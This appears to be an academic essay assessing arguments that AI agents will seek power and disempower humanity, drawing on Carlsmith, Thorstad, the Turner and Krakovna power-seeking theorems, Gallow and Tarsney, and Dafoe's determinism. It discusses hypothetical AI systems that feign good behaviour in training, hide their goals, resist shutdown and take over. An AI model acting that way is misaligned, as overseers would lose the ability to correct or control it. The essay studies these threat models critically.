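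Sticking to tools is also harder than it sounds. In an example from Carlsmith, a company wants to automate its chief executive's work. One system generates plans, another predicts how much each would earn, another predicts whether a panel of people would judge it legal and ethical, and another divides the chosen plan into tasks. None of these systems is trying to maximise earnings, but together they behave like an agent that is. A society that wanted only tools would therefore have to regulate how people connect them as well as which ones they make. It could require a person to approve each plan, but that person would be the slowest part of the system, so the company would save time by skipping the approval.

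A footnote in Carlsmith's report quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who thinks that people and the free market really want autonomous agents. Laws and fear of accidents may slow or stop their adoption, Branwen writes, "but the pressure will always be there". This is about as determinist as the report gets, and even here laws may prevent adoption despite the pressure. People will always be under some pressure to evade taxes too, yet many countries collect most of what they are owed.

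The Incentives premise is a prediction about what buyers, companies and governments will reward. It may well be right, but a society could make it false by changing the rewards, for instance by holding companies liable for whatever their agents do.

### Goals that nobody chose

Developers have already started to build agents on purpose. Bales and colleagues mention an early attempt, Auto-GPT, which gave ChatGPT access to the internet and the means to act on a goal. Suppose a society goes much further and chooses to hand much of its work to open-ended agents. If nobody in it wants agents that would disempower humanity, why would it end up with them?

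The usual answer is what Thorstad calls the argument from misalignment. Its first premise is that humanity will soon build and use a wide range of misaligned agents. Its second is that misaligned agents would probably pursue certain things to a degree that would disempower humanity. Carlsmith and Leonard Dung defend versions of this argument, as do Richard Ngo and Adam Bales.

Thorstad objects that "misaligned" has to mean something different in each premise. Ngo and Bales call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective, and Dung counts a system as aligned only if its goals match those its designers want it to have. By either standard, a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned. Developers will plausibly release systems with flaws that small, but such a flaw gives a system no reason to overthrow humanity. For the second premise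 to be plausible, an agent would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it would accept human disempowerment to get it.

The evidence for misalignment that severe is weaker. Thorstad reviews the standard examples. One system lost points for every dry tomato it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. These systems were very simple, and Thorstad thinks modern language models are less likely to make such mistakes because they understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

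That experiment shows that the model could tell a monstrous plan from an acceptable one. It is weak evidence about what a system would do after months of work on a hard problem, if the monstrous plan were the only one that seemed to be succeeding. In a short conversation, the model loses nothing by refusing. Carlsmith anticipated this kind of reply. He argues that any very capable system will understand what people want, and that the main difficulty is getting it to pursue this for its own sake. If developers trained sophisticated agents to collect bananas in a world full of people, the agents might understand what people want and still care only about bananas.

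Carlsmith's explanation of how this could happen depends on the way developers make AI systems. Developers search through a huge number of possible systems for one that scores well, rather than writing the objectives in, and several different objectives can produce the same score. Suppose that developers train a system to reach the exit of a maze, and every exit in training has a green arrow beside it. The system might learn to look for exits or for green arrows, and nobody will be able to tell which until it enters a maze with the arrow somewhere else. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but many of them use contraception.

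A strategically aware system might also behave well in training in order to be released. Many different final goals would give it a reason to do this, so good behaviour is weak evidence of which goals it has. Ngo and Bales likewise argue that such goals would be hard to detect, both because developers don't fully understand their systems and because a system might benefit from hiding its goals.

How worrying this is depends on the kind of error training produces. Grace compares learning values to learning faces. A child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose, but an image generator trained on thousands of photographs almost never does. If AI systems learn human values as well as they learn faces, their values may differ from any one person's no more than other people's do. But Grace makes an exception for a system that only pretends to share the values it was trained on, since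 its real values could be almost anything. More training data should reduce ordinary errors, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent pretence. In reply to a critic who found the evidence dated, Cappelen and colleagues point to recent tests in which advanced language models deceived their overseers, so the evidence no longer comes only from very simple systems.

Thorstad is right that the familiar examples, such as those involving keys and tomatoes, don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. But the power-seeking argument may not need such a strong claim. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires a wide range of agents to be likely to go to extremes, whereas Carlsmith's Power-Seeking premise requires only that some of the agents in use do great damage. If a society runs millions of agents, a small proportion could be enough. The argument would then need estimates of that proportion and of how much harm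 those agents could do among all the others, and the familiar examples can't provide either estimate.

Goals that nobody chose may still result from decisions that people could have made differently, so under Bimber's distinction they don't necessarily show technology following its own course. In this case, people decided to search for systems that score well and to release the results without understanding them. Carlsmith points out that engineers make bridges and aircraft safe partly by understanding the physical principles behind each part, while AI companies can train and sell larger models without any comparable understanding. A society could require that understanding first, or spend much more on finding methods that give developers direct control over a system's objectives. Alignment Difficulty is therefore a claim about the methods people will have by the time they can build APS systems,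 and Carlsmith calls this a moving target.

A society can choose which methods to try, but not whether they work. If every practical way of building very capable agents turned out to leave their goals uncertain, Alignment Difficulty would be true even if people could choose freely among them. People could still decline to build the agents, and a fact about what is difficult to build doesn't amount to determinism.

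### Who releases them and who stops them

Carlsmith doesn't expect companies to release systems that obviously misbehave, because customers would avoid them, as they would avoid an aircraft that often crashed or a house-cleaning robot that killed cats. He worries about systems that behave well enough to be useful but become dangerous later. A company might release one because the system had passed every test, because the profit seemed worth a small risk, or because a rival was about to release something similar.

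The number of developers also matters. Suppose that twenty companies can each build such a system, and each has a 5% chance of releasing a dangerous one. If the chances are independent, there is about a 64% chance that at least one company will. From outside, this could look like a technology that nobody can stop, although each company will probably behave responsibly. But if a licensing law reduced the number of companies to two, the probability would fall to about 10%.

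Disempowerment then requires people to fail to correct the problem. Carlsmith expects product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans after serious incidents, and he thinks even very harmful failures might be containable. He notes that people have held back from human cloning, and that the use of nuclear power fell in some countries after accidents. Jedlička's complaint about scenarios in which society never fights back therefore doesn't apply to Carlsmith. He thinks correction might still fail, but mostly for practical reasons. AI could improve too fast for institutions to keep up, systems might hide their intentions for years after release, and the safest methods might produce less capable systems, which would put careful developers at a disadvantage.

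Disempowerment is compatible with a belief in social choice. People who are free to change course may try to do so too late, and the premise is about what would happen if the agents had by then gained enough power to stop them. The test shows that both this premise and Power-Seeking are partly predictions about people's choices, but it doesn't show how well people will choose.

The catastrophe premise is the least affected by the question of determinism, since it concerns how bad the outcome would be. Even so, Carlsmith limits it to disempowerment that people didn't intend. He thinks sharing power with AI systems might eventually be right, especially if they turn out to be conscious and cooperative, but he wants people to choose it knowingly rather than have it forced on them.

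## What the power-seeking theorems prove and what they assume

A theorem about what would serve most goals could spare people from guessing what AI systems will learn to want. Most attempts to prove one build on *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), by Turner, Smith and colleagues. Critics such as Thorstad accept the mathematics but doubt that it implies much about real AI systems.

### States, rewards and power

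A Markov decision process is a simple model of an agent that makes one choice after another. It has a set of states, the actions available in each state, and a rule, sometimes involving chance, for which state comes next. For a delivery robot, the state might be its position and battery level, and the actions might be to drive north, drive south or recharge. The next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the robot got there.

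A reward function gives each state a number for how good it is to be there. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If γ is close to 0, little beyond the next step counts, and if it is close to 1, rewards many steps away still count heavily. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and an optimal policy earns at least as much discounted reward as any other.

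Turner and colleagues treat a reward function as a goal. The power of a state is then how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many goals:

Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the discounted reward that an optimal agent would collect from state s onwards. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer change it. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

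Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can move from a state to either of two others and stay there, the original state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With three states to choose from, its power would be 3/4.

These figures depend on which goals go into the average. If the average included only the goal of being switched off, the off state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues avoid this dependence by starting from any reward function and considering every way of swapping its rewards among the states. If one state offers copies of all the options that another offers, at least as many of the resulting reward functions give the first state more power as give the second more. Under somewhat stricter conditions, an action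 that leads to more options is optimal for at least as many of these reward functions as an action that leads to fewer.

For an agent that cares only about its average reward in the very long run, most ways of reassigning rewards among states make it best to avoid any given final state, as long as there are several others. In a Pac-Man position where going left means death, it is therefore best to go another way under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own score.

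These results are not true by definition, since the better next step can be a state with less power. In one of the paper's examples, one state gives access to three final states and its neighbour to only two of them. The first state has more power, but with random rewards the neighbour is the better next step two times out of three, because the more powerful state is a detour for most goals.

### One way to stop and two ways to go on

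Suppose an agent can either shut down or keep running. If it keeps running, it can spend the rest of its existence painting fences or weeding gardens. Suppose also that getting started takes no time, and that the three outcomes are assigned a high, a middling and a low reward in random order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so keeping running is best in the other four.

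The proof of the general theorem uses the same idea. If an order puts shutdown first, swapping the rewards of shutdown and painting puts painting first, and swapping those of shutdown and weeding instead puts weeding first. Each order that favours shutdown therefore produces two that favour going on, and no two swaps produce the same order.

"Four out of six" is a count of orders, and it is a probability only if all six are equally likely. Turner and colleagues don't claim that they are. They allow in a footnote that some relabellings may be more likely than others in practice, and they add in the discussion that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Suppose developers train the agent to accept shutdown and are fairly successful, so that each of the two orders with shutdown on top has a probability of 40% and each of the other four has 5%. Going on is still best in four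 orders out of six, but there is only a 20% chance that it is best for the agent they have trained.

Like Goal Realization, the theorem doesn't presuppose technological determinism. But forecasting from it requires an assumption about how likely each order is. That likelihood depends on what developers try to train and how well their methods work.

Thorstad changes the other half of the example, replacing the shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and it does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states, the agent has eleven possible outcomes. With random rewards, each is equally likely to be the best, so entering Dreamland is optimal nine times out of eleven.

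| Version of the example | Stopping is best | Going on is best |
|---|---|---|
| One shutdown state, all orders equally likely | 33% | 67% |
| One shutdown state, training favours shutdown | 80% | 20% |
| Nine Dreamland states with separate random rewards | 82% | 18% |
| Nine Dreamland states that the agent values equally | 33% | 67% |

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive replies. They could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then developers could remove the danger by telling their agents about Dreamland. Or they could say that an intelligent agent would notice that counting sheep in one state is much like counting sheep in another, so the nine states would count as one, as in the last row of the table. But then counting states doesn't tell us what the agent will do until we know which differences between states matter to it.

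The percentages in the first and third rows measure the share of separately rewarded final states on each side of the choice. Whoever builds the model decides how finely to divide those states, and splitting one outcome into several can raise the percentage for its side without changing the outcome itself. The percentages would measure a tendency of real AI systems only if the states matched distinctions that mattered to those systems' goals and training spread the goals evenly over those states.

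### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

Even if most agents avoided shutdown, this wouldn't show that they wanted to disempower anyone. Thorstad calls this problem premise shifting. Resistance to shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to take over, but it doesn't explain why the agent would try. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They write that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers other agents.

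Power in this sense also need not be sinister or come at anyone's expense. An agent that wants to save the whales has reason to put itself in a better position to save them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings just by suggesting some. Each has complete power over the pizza without taking any power from the others. Agents become rivals for power when they want different things and won't give way.

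Thorstad is right about the gap in the argument, but a system that avoided shutdown would be a serious problem even if it had no wish to take over. Much of Carlsmith's hope that people will correct dangerous systems depends on people being able to recall those systems.

Thorstad's other objection is that relabelling an agent's values tells us little about how it will behave. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, but if we swapped the values he gives to those two outcomes, he would rob her. If blackmail and murder are also options, most ways of shuffling his values favour some crime. These extra options don't make him more likely to commit a crime, though, because he didn't get his values at random from his upbringing. He thinks that if a superintelligent agent with imperfect but reasonable training preferred shutdown to disempowering humanity, that wouldn't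 just be luck.

This objection itself assumes that training attaches roughly the right values to the outcomes that matter. We can't use the model to check this, because it doesn't include training.

### Agents that learn their goals

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that the tendency to seek power doesn't depend on optimality, which matters because real AI systems are rarely optimal. It is enough for a decision-making procedure to be retargetable, which means roughly that changing the goal can redirect the agent from one set of outcomes to another. They find this property in a range of procedures, including some that learn from experience, and apply the result to the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

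For example, an agent might always settle for its second-favourite outcome. In the fences and gardens case, shutdown comes second in two of the six orders, so this agent also keeps running in the other four. The theorem wouldn't apply to an agent that shut down on request regardless of its rewards, because that agent wouldn't be retargetable in this respect.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) add training to the model. They start with all the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training, which they call the training-compatible goal set. Several goals may fit, as with the exits and green arrows in Carlsmith's maze. In the video game CoinRun, developers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

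Krakovna and Kramar then put a trained agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. Training never covered shutdown or any of the other states the agent can reach from there, so swapping the rewards of those states doesn't change what the agent did in training. The agent can collect the reward for shutdown only once, but if it carries on, it can return to some other state repeatedly and collect that state's reward each time. Whenever a goal favours shutdown, swapping these two rewards therefore produces a goal that favours carrying on. If there are n such states that a patient enough agent would revisit often enough, n out of every n + 1 training-compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown, which is 90% when n is nine.

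The proof requires several assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- The goal is a random draw from the training-compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions, and no reward is negative.
- The agent cares enough about later rewards.
- The agent can't get back from the new situation to any state that it visited in training.

The random draw matters most because it means that training has no influence on what the agent values in states it hasn't visited. If developers practised shutdown with an agent a thousand times in the laboratory, one would expect some of this training to carry over to a warehouse. But if being shut down in a warehouse counts as a new state in the model, its reward is as random as if the agent had never practised shutdown. Training may carry over badly, as it did in CoinRun, but the agent there still did something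 closely related to what it had practised, rather than picking a new goal at random.

Krakovna and Kramar therefore answer part of Thorstad's complaint. They show that agents can behave perfectly in training and still have goals that favour avoiding shutdown, and that there may be many such goals. They don't show how often training produces these goals. Developers can influence how often it does by varying the situations they train on, though they can't guarantee that the right goal will carry over to new situations.

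### What random desires would favour

*Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, also starts from random goals but reaches a much less alarming conclusion. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia about whose desires we know nothing. Each possible outcome satisfies those desires to a random degree, independent of the other outcomes. Gallow counts a choice as convergent if Sia is more likely than chance to make it, so with ten options the probability only has to be above 10%.

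Even by this lenient standard, Gallow doesn't find a general tendency to pursue survival, resources, technology or intelligence. Sia's random desires produce only three biases:

- Sia favours choices that leave less to chance. An option that could lead to many outcomes averages good and bad ones, while an option with one certain outcome is more often the best on the list and also more often the worst. In one illustration with three options, the probabilities are about 38%, 33% and 29%.
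- Sia favours choices that allow more choices later. If it can take today's prize or wait for one of many others, it will probably wait, because the first prize is unlikely to be the one it wants most.
- In many situations, Sia favours keeping its present desires, as Bostrom expected.

Some philosophers dispute the last of these. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

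Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to show that the option that leads to more choices can also be the one that risks death. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same decision again. Playing leads to more choices, so a Sia with random desires will probably play. It's also unclear whether Sia would have more choices in a world without people, because other agents often force an agent to make decisions. Trying to get rid of humanity could also leave a lot to chance, because the outcome would depend on how people responded.

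When Gallow posted a draft of the paper on GreaterWrong, a commenter objected that it compared the wrong things. Gallow had proved that, given any two complete plans, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. The commenter imagined an agent that makes a million small changes to the world. It could instead spend its first step on better technology, which would make each of the remaining 999,999 changes ten times as large. Any given plan that starts with technology is equally likely to be better or worse than any given plan that doesn't, but the best plan of all might still nearly always start with technology.

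The example with fences and gardens shows how both can be true. The agent is as likely to prefer shutdown to painting as painting to shutdown, and the same goes for weeding. But staying on is still best in four of the six possible preference orders, because it includes two plans, painting and weeding. To know whether an AI system will begin by gathering resources, we have to compare all the plans that begin that way with all those that don't.

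Gallow replied that two biases oppose each other: more plans may begin with a step towards power, but those plans may also leave more to chance. Gallow had no idea which bias would be stronger in the commenter's example. The commenter answered that if the world were fully predictable and the number of available actions were kept the same, neither bias would apply and better technology would still be an advantage. That is plausible, but nobody in the exchange proved it.

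Another commenter doubted that Sia's desires for different worlds would be independent, because an agent will probably value similar worlds similarly. Dreamland has the same problem. The commenter also thought, much as Goertzel does, that the only non-arbitrary distribution of goals is the one that actual training produces. Gallow had asked another skeptic of the model which distribution would be better. That is a fair question to ask people whose arguments rely on claims about most possible goals.

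Cappelen and colleagues cite Gallow's work when they write that researchers are still finding out how strong instrumental convergence arguments are.

### How much power is within reach

Tarsney tries to identify what is true in the claim that power is a convergent goal, while assuming as little as possible about what the agent wants. The model is a decision tree in which the agent's choices and chance events lead to a final outcome. Tarsney's random agent maximises expected utility, is as likely to favour one outcome as another, and prefers some outcomes to others.

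In the simplest sense, position A gives an agent more power than position B if the agent can do everything from A that it can do from B, and more. A random agent is more likely than not to choose A. In a more demanding sense, A gives more power if it improves the agent's chances no matter what the agent wants, as extra money or computing power might. A random agent will then choose A with probability 1.

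This supports some of Bostrom's list. If an agent that stays alive can always decide to do nothing, it can bring about whatever would have happened had it died, and usually much more. This argument avoids the problem with Dreamland because it doesn't depend on counting outcomes. One set of options would still include the other if an outcome were divided into nine.

But few real choices are like that. Taking a job in Leeds, for example, makes some things possible and rules out others. To cover more cases, Tarsney allows for relabelled outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues do, but proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict what random agents will prefer.

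Suppose there are four prizes and an agent can enter one of two lotteries. In the first, it rules out one prize and has an equal chance of getting each of the other three. In the second, it chooses one prize to have a 1/2 chance of getting, and has a 1/6 chance of getting each of the others. Someone who would be happy with any prize except the tin of sardines should enter the first lottery, because it is certain to give them something they like, while the second leaves a 1/6 chance of sardines. Someone who wants only the bicycle should enter the second, which gives them a 1/2 chance of getting it instead of 1/3. So even if we know that an agent's favourites are random, we can't tell which lottery it will enter unless we also know how easily it is satisfied.

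Tarsney's result is more informative when an agent has a good chance of getting nearly absolute power. Such power would let the agent bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, so agents with very different goals would find it useful. Most agents that maximise expected utility would then be tempted to seek it, unless doing so had serious drawbacks or they could expect to do very well without it. The result predicts much less in a world where many agents hold power and trying to get more is risky.

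Whether an AI system has such an opportunity depends partly on people. The prediction would be more relevant if a government gave one system control of its army, banks and power stations than if it divided these jobs among many systems and kept people in charge. Tarsney's theorem is compatible with either arrangement.

Tarsney doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random goals, and allows that they may not want power or may use it well. An agent might also dislike power-seeking in itself. But Tarsney adds that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. Thorstad and Gallow show that the theorems don't make a takeover likely, but not that a takeover is unlikely enough to ignore.

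### The world and the agent's way of choosing

Turner has since rejected a stronger claim, that instrumental convergence is a fact about the world and does not depend on how an AI system thinks. Some writers on AI risk argue that carrying out a plan picked at random from all those that would achieve some extremely ambitious technological feat would very probably kill everyone. On this view, the danger comes from the task and would exist whatever the system was like.

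Turner replies that the world determines what is possible and what an agent must give up to get it, but not which plan the agent picks. If a corridor has apples in a room at one end, bananas in a room at the other, and doors that open only one way, nobody in it can have both kinds of fruit. But whether someone ends up with an apple depends on which fruit they prefer. Similarly, safe plans for a hard task may be less likely to succeed than dangerous ones. The world determines how much less likely, but whether an AI system accepts the lower chance of success depends on how it chooses. Even the idea of a random plan includes an assumption about choosing, since real systems don't pick their plans at random.

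Commenters raised several objections. Some concerned Turner's use of the word "psychology", which one commenter thought would make readers imagine a human mind. Another made a more substantial point using gas as an example. Suppose you close an opening between two containers of gas, hoping to trap nearly all the gas on one side. You will fail, and the basic reason is that very few arrangements of the particles put nearly all of them on one side. In principle, you could have built a device that tracked every particle and let it through in only one direction, but this hardly affects the explanation. Similarly, if nearly all successful plans were equally dangerous, their number might explain a disaster just as well. The commenter wasn't sure that AI was like this, but thought Turner needed to show more than that a safe way of choosing plans was possible in principle.

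Turner answered that it would still be wrong to blame the set of plans rather than the way a system selects from it. That is true, but the commenter has a point about emphasis. If safe plans are extremely rare or require a lot of resources, only a very selective agent will find and choose one, and we mostly need to know how rare they are. How the agent chooses matters much more if safe plans are common.

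The dispute over the order of inventions is similar. Barnett and colleagues treat that order as a fact about nature. Drago replies that it doesn't settle what people do next, which resembles Turner's reply. A determinist could borrow the gas example to argue that if almost every practical route to a technology passed through the same earlier invention, it would matter little who the inventors were or what they wanted.

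How much the inventors matter therefore depends on how many routes there are and how much they differ in the resources they require. Gilfillan's list of 21 means of flying suggests that there are sometimes many routes. Nobody has a comparable list of the plans open to a superintelligent machine. The two cases also differ because developers train AI systems and so have some influence over how those systems choose, whereas nobody designed the world's inventors. One could therefore believe that inventions come in a fixed order and still think that an AI system's plans depend a great deal on the people who trained it.

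## When usefulness explains what happens

Birds have hollow bones because hollow bones make it easier to fly. This is a functional explanation, which explains why something exists or happens by its use. A determinist who thinks the power loom spread because it made cheaper cloth explains history in the same way, and someone who expects AI systems to gather resources because resources are useful makes the same kind of prediction. But usefulness can't bring anything about by itself, since a cure for baldness would have been useful for thousands of years and still doesn't exist.

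### Cohen and Elster on Marx

In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), the philosopher G. A. Cohen defended Marx's view that technology drives history. The philosopher Joshua Cohen reviewed the book and reduced the theory to four claims, two of which matter here. The development thesis is that human productive power tends to increase over time. The social adaptation thesis is that social arrangements rise and fall according to how much they contribute to that increase. On this account, wage labour replaced the feudal ties that kept peasants on a lord's land because it allowed production to grow further. Together the two theses come close to both halves of Kline's definition of determinism.

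Such explanations seem to run backwards, because wage labour could raise output only after people had adopted it, and a later event can't cause an earlier one. G. A. Cohen answered that people adopted wage labour because it was already true that doing so would raise output, just as a dropped glass breaks because it was already fragile. The theory then needs a general law that when a new arrangement would develop production, it tends to come about. Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022) points out that Cohen didn't think this law conflicted with free will. People change their institutions by making choices, and the theory predicts what they will choose.

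Cohen also thought that one could have good evidence for such a law without knowing how it works. Before Darwin, naturalists already had reason to believe that animals have their organs because those organs are useful, although nobody could explain how usefulness produced them.

The social theorist Jon Elster disagreed. He and Cohen were allies in other respects, and according to The New York Review of Books, they helped edit a series of books meant to free Marxist thought from discredited methods. Elster considered functional explanation one of those methods. In *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982), he argued that Marxists should explain events by the choices of individuals and how those choices interact. He accepted functional explanation in biology, where natural selection connects an organ's usefulness with its presence, but in social science he wanted to see such a connection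 in each case.

One of Elster's examples comes from Marx, who wrote that when banks lend to able people without money, the capitalist class gains talented recruits and becomes more secure. That may be true, but bankers lend to earn interest. The benefit to their class doesn't explain the loans unless it causes bankers to make them.

Cohen was right that people can know that something works before they know how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood what it did in the body. But they had given it to many patients, whereas Marx's theory can be checked against only a few major changes of economic system. A regularity that nobody can explain is also a poor guide to cases unlike those already observed. Nobody has observed a superintelligent machine, so anyone making a forecast about one can't rely on a track record and has to identify a mechanism and give reasons to expect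 it to operate.

### Foresight and selection

Cohen discussed an industry that moves to large factories because they make shoes more cheaply. This could happen through foresight, if managers work out that expanding would cut their costs and expand for that reason. It could also happen through selection among rivals, if managers expand for other reasons, such as vanity or a wish to employ a relative, and the firms that stay small then go bankrupt.

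The two mechanisms don't always lead to the same result. Elster emphasised in his earlier work that natural selection favours only what is advantageous at each step, while people can accept a loss now for a larger gain later. A hungry farmer, for example, can keep back seed for next year's crop. Most of the means on Bostrom's list also involve an early loss for a later gain. A system that gathers resources before it starts on its task will at first get less done than one that starts at once. A planner can see why the delay is worthwhile, but selection will favour the slower system only if it stays in use long enough for the later gain to outweigh the early loss.

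Selection also needs many variants and many rounds, while a planner can do something useful the first time it has the chance. So if AI systems seek power because they plan, a single system could seek it without rivals or predecessors.

Classical determinism had no such planner. People in a society do plan, but for their own purposes, which is why Soviet factory managers passed up improvements that would have helped the whole economy. Heilbroner's account relies on the market, rather than a planner, to determine which machines spread.

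Elster's complaint about the bankers doesn't apply to the AI argument, because there the agent that benefits also makes the choice. But naming a mechanism is easier than showing that it will operate. For the usefulness of resources to explain why an AI system gathers them, the system would have to:

- have a goal that extends beyond the task in front of it,
- recognise that more resources would help with that goal,
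- have no stronger reason to leave them alone, and
- act on the conclusion.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. A system that only tries to finish the current paragraph has little use for a bank account. Thorstad's remarks about robbing banks concern an agent with a stronger reason not to rob one. A chatbot might write an excellent essay on why Omohundro's chess robot would resist shutdown, yet not resist its own shutdown.

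Carlsmith's definition of an APS system already includes planning and an understanding of power. This makes instrumental convergence easier to defend for APS systems, but only by moving part of the argument into other premises. One has to argue separately that people will build systems that fit the definition and that training will give them goals that extend far enough.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry calls the argument from instrumental convergence weak and speculative compared with the argument from evolution. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he objects that the instrumental convergence argument depends on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected, whereas natural selection is a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures.

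The comparison is a little unfair, because working out what one needs for a goal and then getting it is also a proven mechanism. People do it whenever they buy a train ticket. Boudry is right to ask for evidence that AI systems will do it for goals that nobody gave them. But a claim that selection will make AI systems selfish would need evidence too, because selection produces selfish creatures only under certain conditions, and Boudry himself denies that AI development meets them.

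The example of a planning agent therefore answers Elster's objection in principle, but how AI systems choose remains an empirical question. The answer doesn't depend on whether technology follows its own course. If a society banned AI agents and a hobbyist built one anyway, the instrumental convergence argument would apply to that agent as much as to any other.

### Dafoe's mechanism for determinism

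Determinists can't point to a planner, but they can appeal to selection. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has developed a version of this idea called military-economic adaptationism, which holds that competition between groups makes technology and society evolve towards whatever wins.

The theory needs three conditions:

1. Groups differ in their technology and in how they organise themselves around it.
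2. These differences last. A group passes on its way of doing things, or others copy it.
3. Military and economic success has a strong influence on which ways of doing things spread.

If all three hold, the groups with more competitive arrangements will grow, and the others will shrink, disappear or change. Over long periods, groups in contact with each other will become more alike in whatever matters for winning, so history will have a direction, though not necessarily one that anybody likes. For example, many early farmers seem to have been less healthy than the foragers around them, but farming fed more people on the same land, and large villages could push small bands aside.

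This process would be very slow if nothing changed until groups were conquered. Dafoe adds what he calls vicarious selection. A government that sees its neighbour lose a war to an army with railways can build railways without first losing a war itself. Its judgement about what would win then replaces the war that would otherwise have decided the matter. Firms do the same when they copy a rival's product before their customers leave.

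Dafoe limits the theory to large groups over long periods, and at a smaller scale he accepts much of what critics of determinism say about choice. This fits Misa's finding about scale, since people try many things for many reasons, and competition later removes some of the results. The theory also applies only where competition is strong. A group that faces no serious rival, such as Japan for a long time under the Tokugawa shoguns, can do without a useful weapon. And where several designs would win equally well, competition doesn't determine which one is adopted.

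He also warns that the theory invites just-so stories, plausible explanations that nobody can check. Suppose someone argues that mass schooling spread because literate recruits made better soldiers. If it hadn't spread, the same person could have argued that armies needed young men in fields and barracks rather than classrooms. To avoid this, one has to say beforehand which arrangements should win and how strong the competition is.

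Dafoe's theory answers the objection that determinists leave out the mechanism, but strict determinists may not want to accept it, because its third condition can be false. If rival states agreed on limits and could check that everyone kept to them, competition would stop favouring the technology they had limited. By Bimber's test, the theory falls short of technological determinism, because the pressure comes from how groups deal with each other and not from the laws of nature.

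### States that want different things

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz reasoned about states in much the way that Omohundro and Bostrom later reasoned about machines. In *Reckless States and Realism*, John Mearsheimer explains that Waltz built his theory on two assumptions. States live in anarchy, meaning that no higher authority stands above them, and their main motive is to survive. Waltz allowed that their other goals could range from conquering the world to being left alone. But a state must survive to pursue those goals, so it has to attend to its power whatever they are.

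How much power a state will pursue is a separate question. As Mearsheimer describes Waltz's theory, states want to be somewhat more powerful than their potential rivals. Waltz thought that a state that tried to get far ahead would frighten the others into joining forces against it. Mearsheimer starts from similar assumptions but concludes that great powers will try to dominate their part of the world. Their disagreement is very similar to the one about whether Goal Pursuit leads to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, since people can agree that everyone has a reason to want power but disagree about whether anyone has a reason to want all of it.

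Lecture notes on Waltz from MIT OpenCourseWare distinguish two ways of criticising his theory. One is that its premises might constrain states less than Waltz supposed. Costa Rica, for instance, has had no army since 1948 and still exists. The other is that the premises might constrain states a great deal but hold only in some periods. France and Germany spent generations arming against each other and now share a currency and a court.

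Both criticisms carry over to AI. An AI system that wanted to stay in operation might find that cooperating with people was a good way to do so. Anarchy is also no more a fixed condition for AI systems than for states. A company in a country with working courts wants money and security too, but it rarely raises an army because it can sue instead. Whether AI systems would be more like states or companies depends on whether people keep enough authority over them, and whether that authority still works against systems much more capable than the people exercising it.

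### Does determinism depend on convergence?

The similarity between Waltz's states and Bostrom's machines suggests that determinism might depend on instrumental convergence, rather than the reverse. Dafoe's theory has to explain why groups that want different things end up with similar technology. A kingdom that wants to spread its religion and a republic that wants to trade in peace both need grain, weapons and money, so both will be interested in whatever their strongest neighbour is using. This is instrumental convergence with groups in place of machines. If power were useful for only a few of the things that groups want, most leaders would have no reason to copy the winners.

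However, only part of the theory depends on this. Selection would also work on groups that wanted nothing, as it works on plants. Selection requires that power help a group last and spread, whether or not power helps the group get what it wants.

The theory therefore depends less on foresight when groups fail more often. Waltz remarked that few states die, while many firms do. There are only about two hundred states, and conquest has rarely eliminated one since 1945. Elimination alone could hardly explain why so many of them acquired similar armies, central banks and power stations within a century or so. Most of them must have copied others, some because they foresaw the advantage and some because a stronger state or a lender insisted. So the best-founded form of determinism relies heavily on convergence to explain what states do, but much less to explain what street-corner restaurants do,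 since they often go out of business.

If this is right, refuting determinism would not refute the instrumental convergence thesis, but showing that groups with different goals don't converge on similar means would damage Dafoe's theory. Determinism also requires that leaders face competition they can't suspend, and that they care more about winning than about what they would give up to win. Thorstad's point about individuals applies to governments too, since they have several goals at once.

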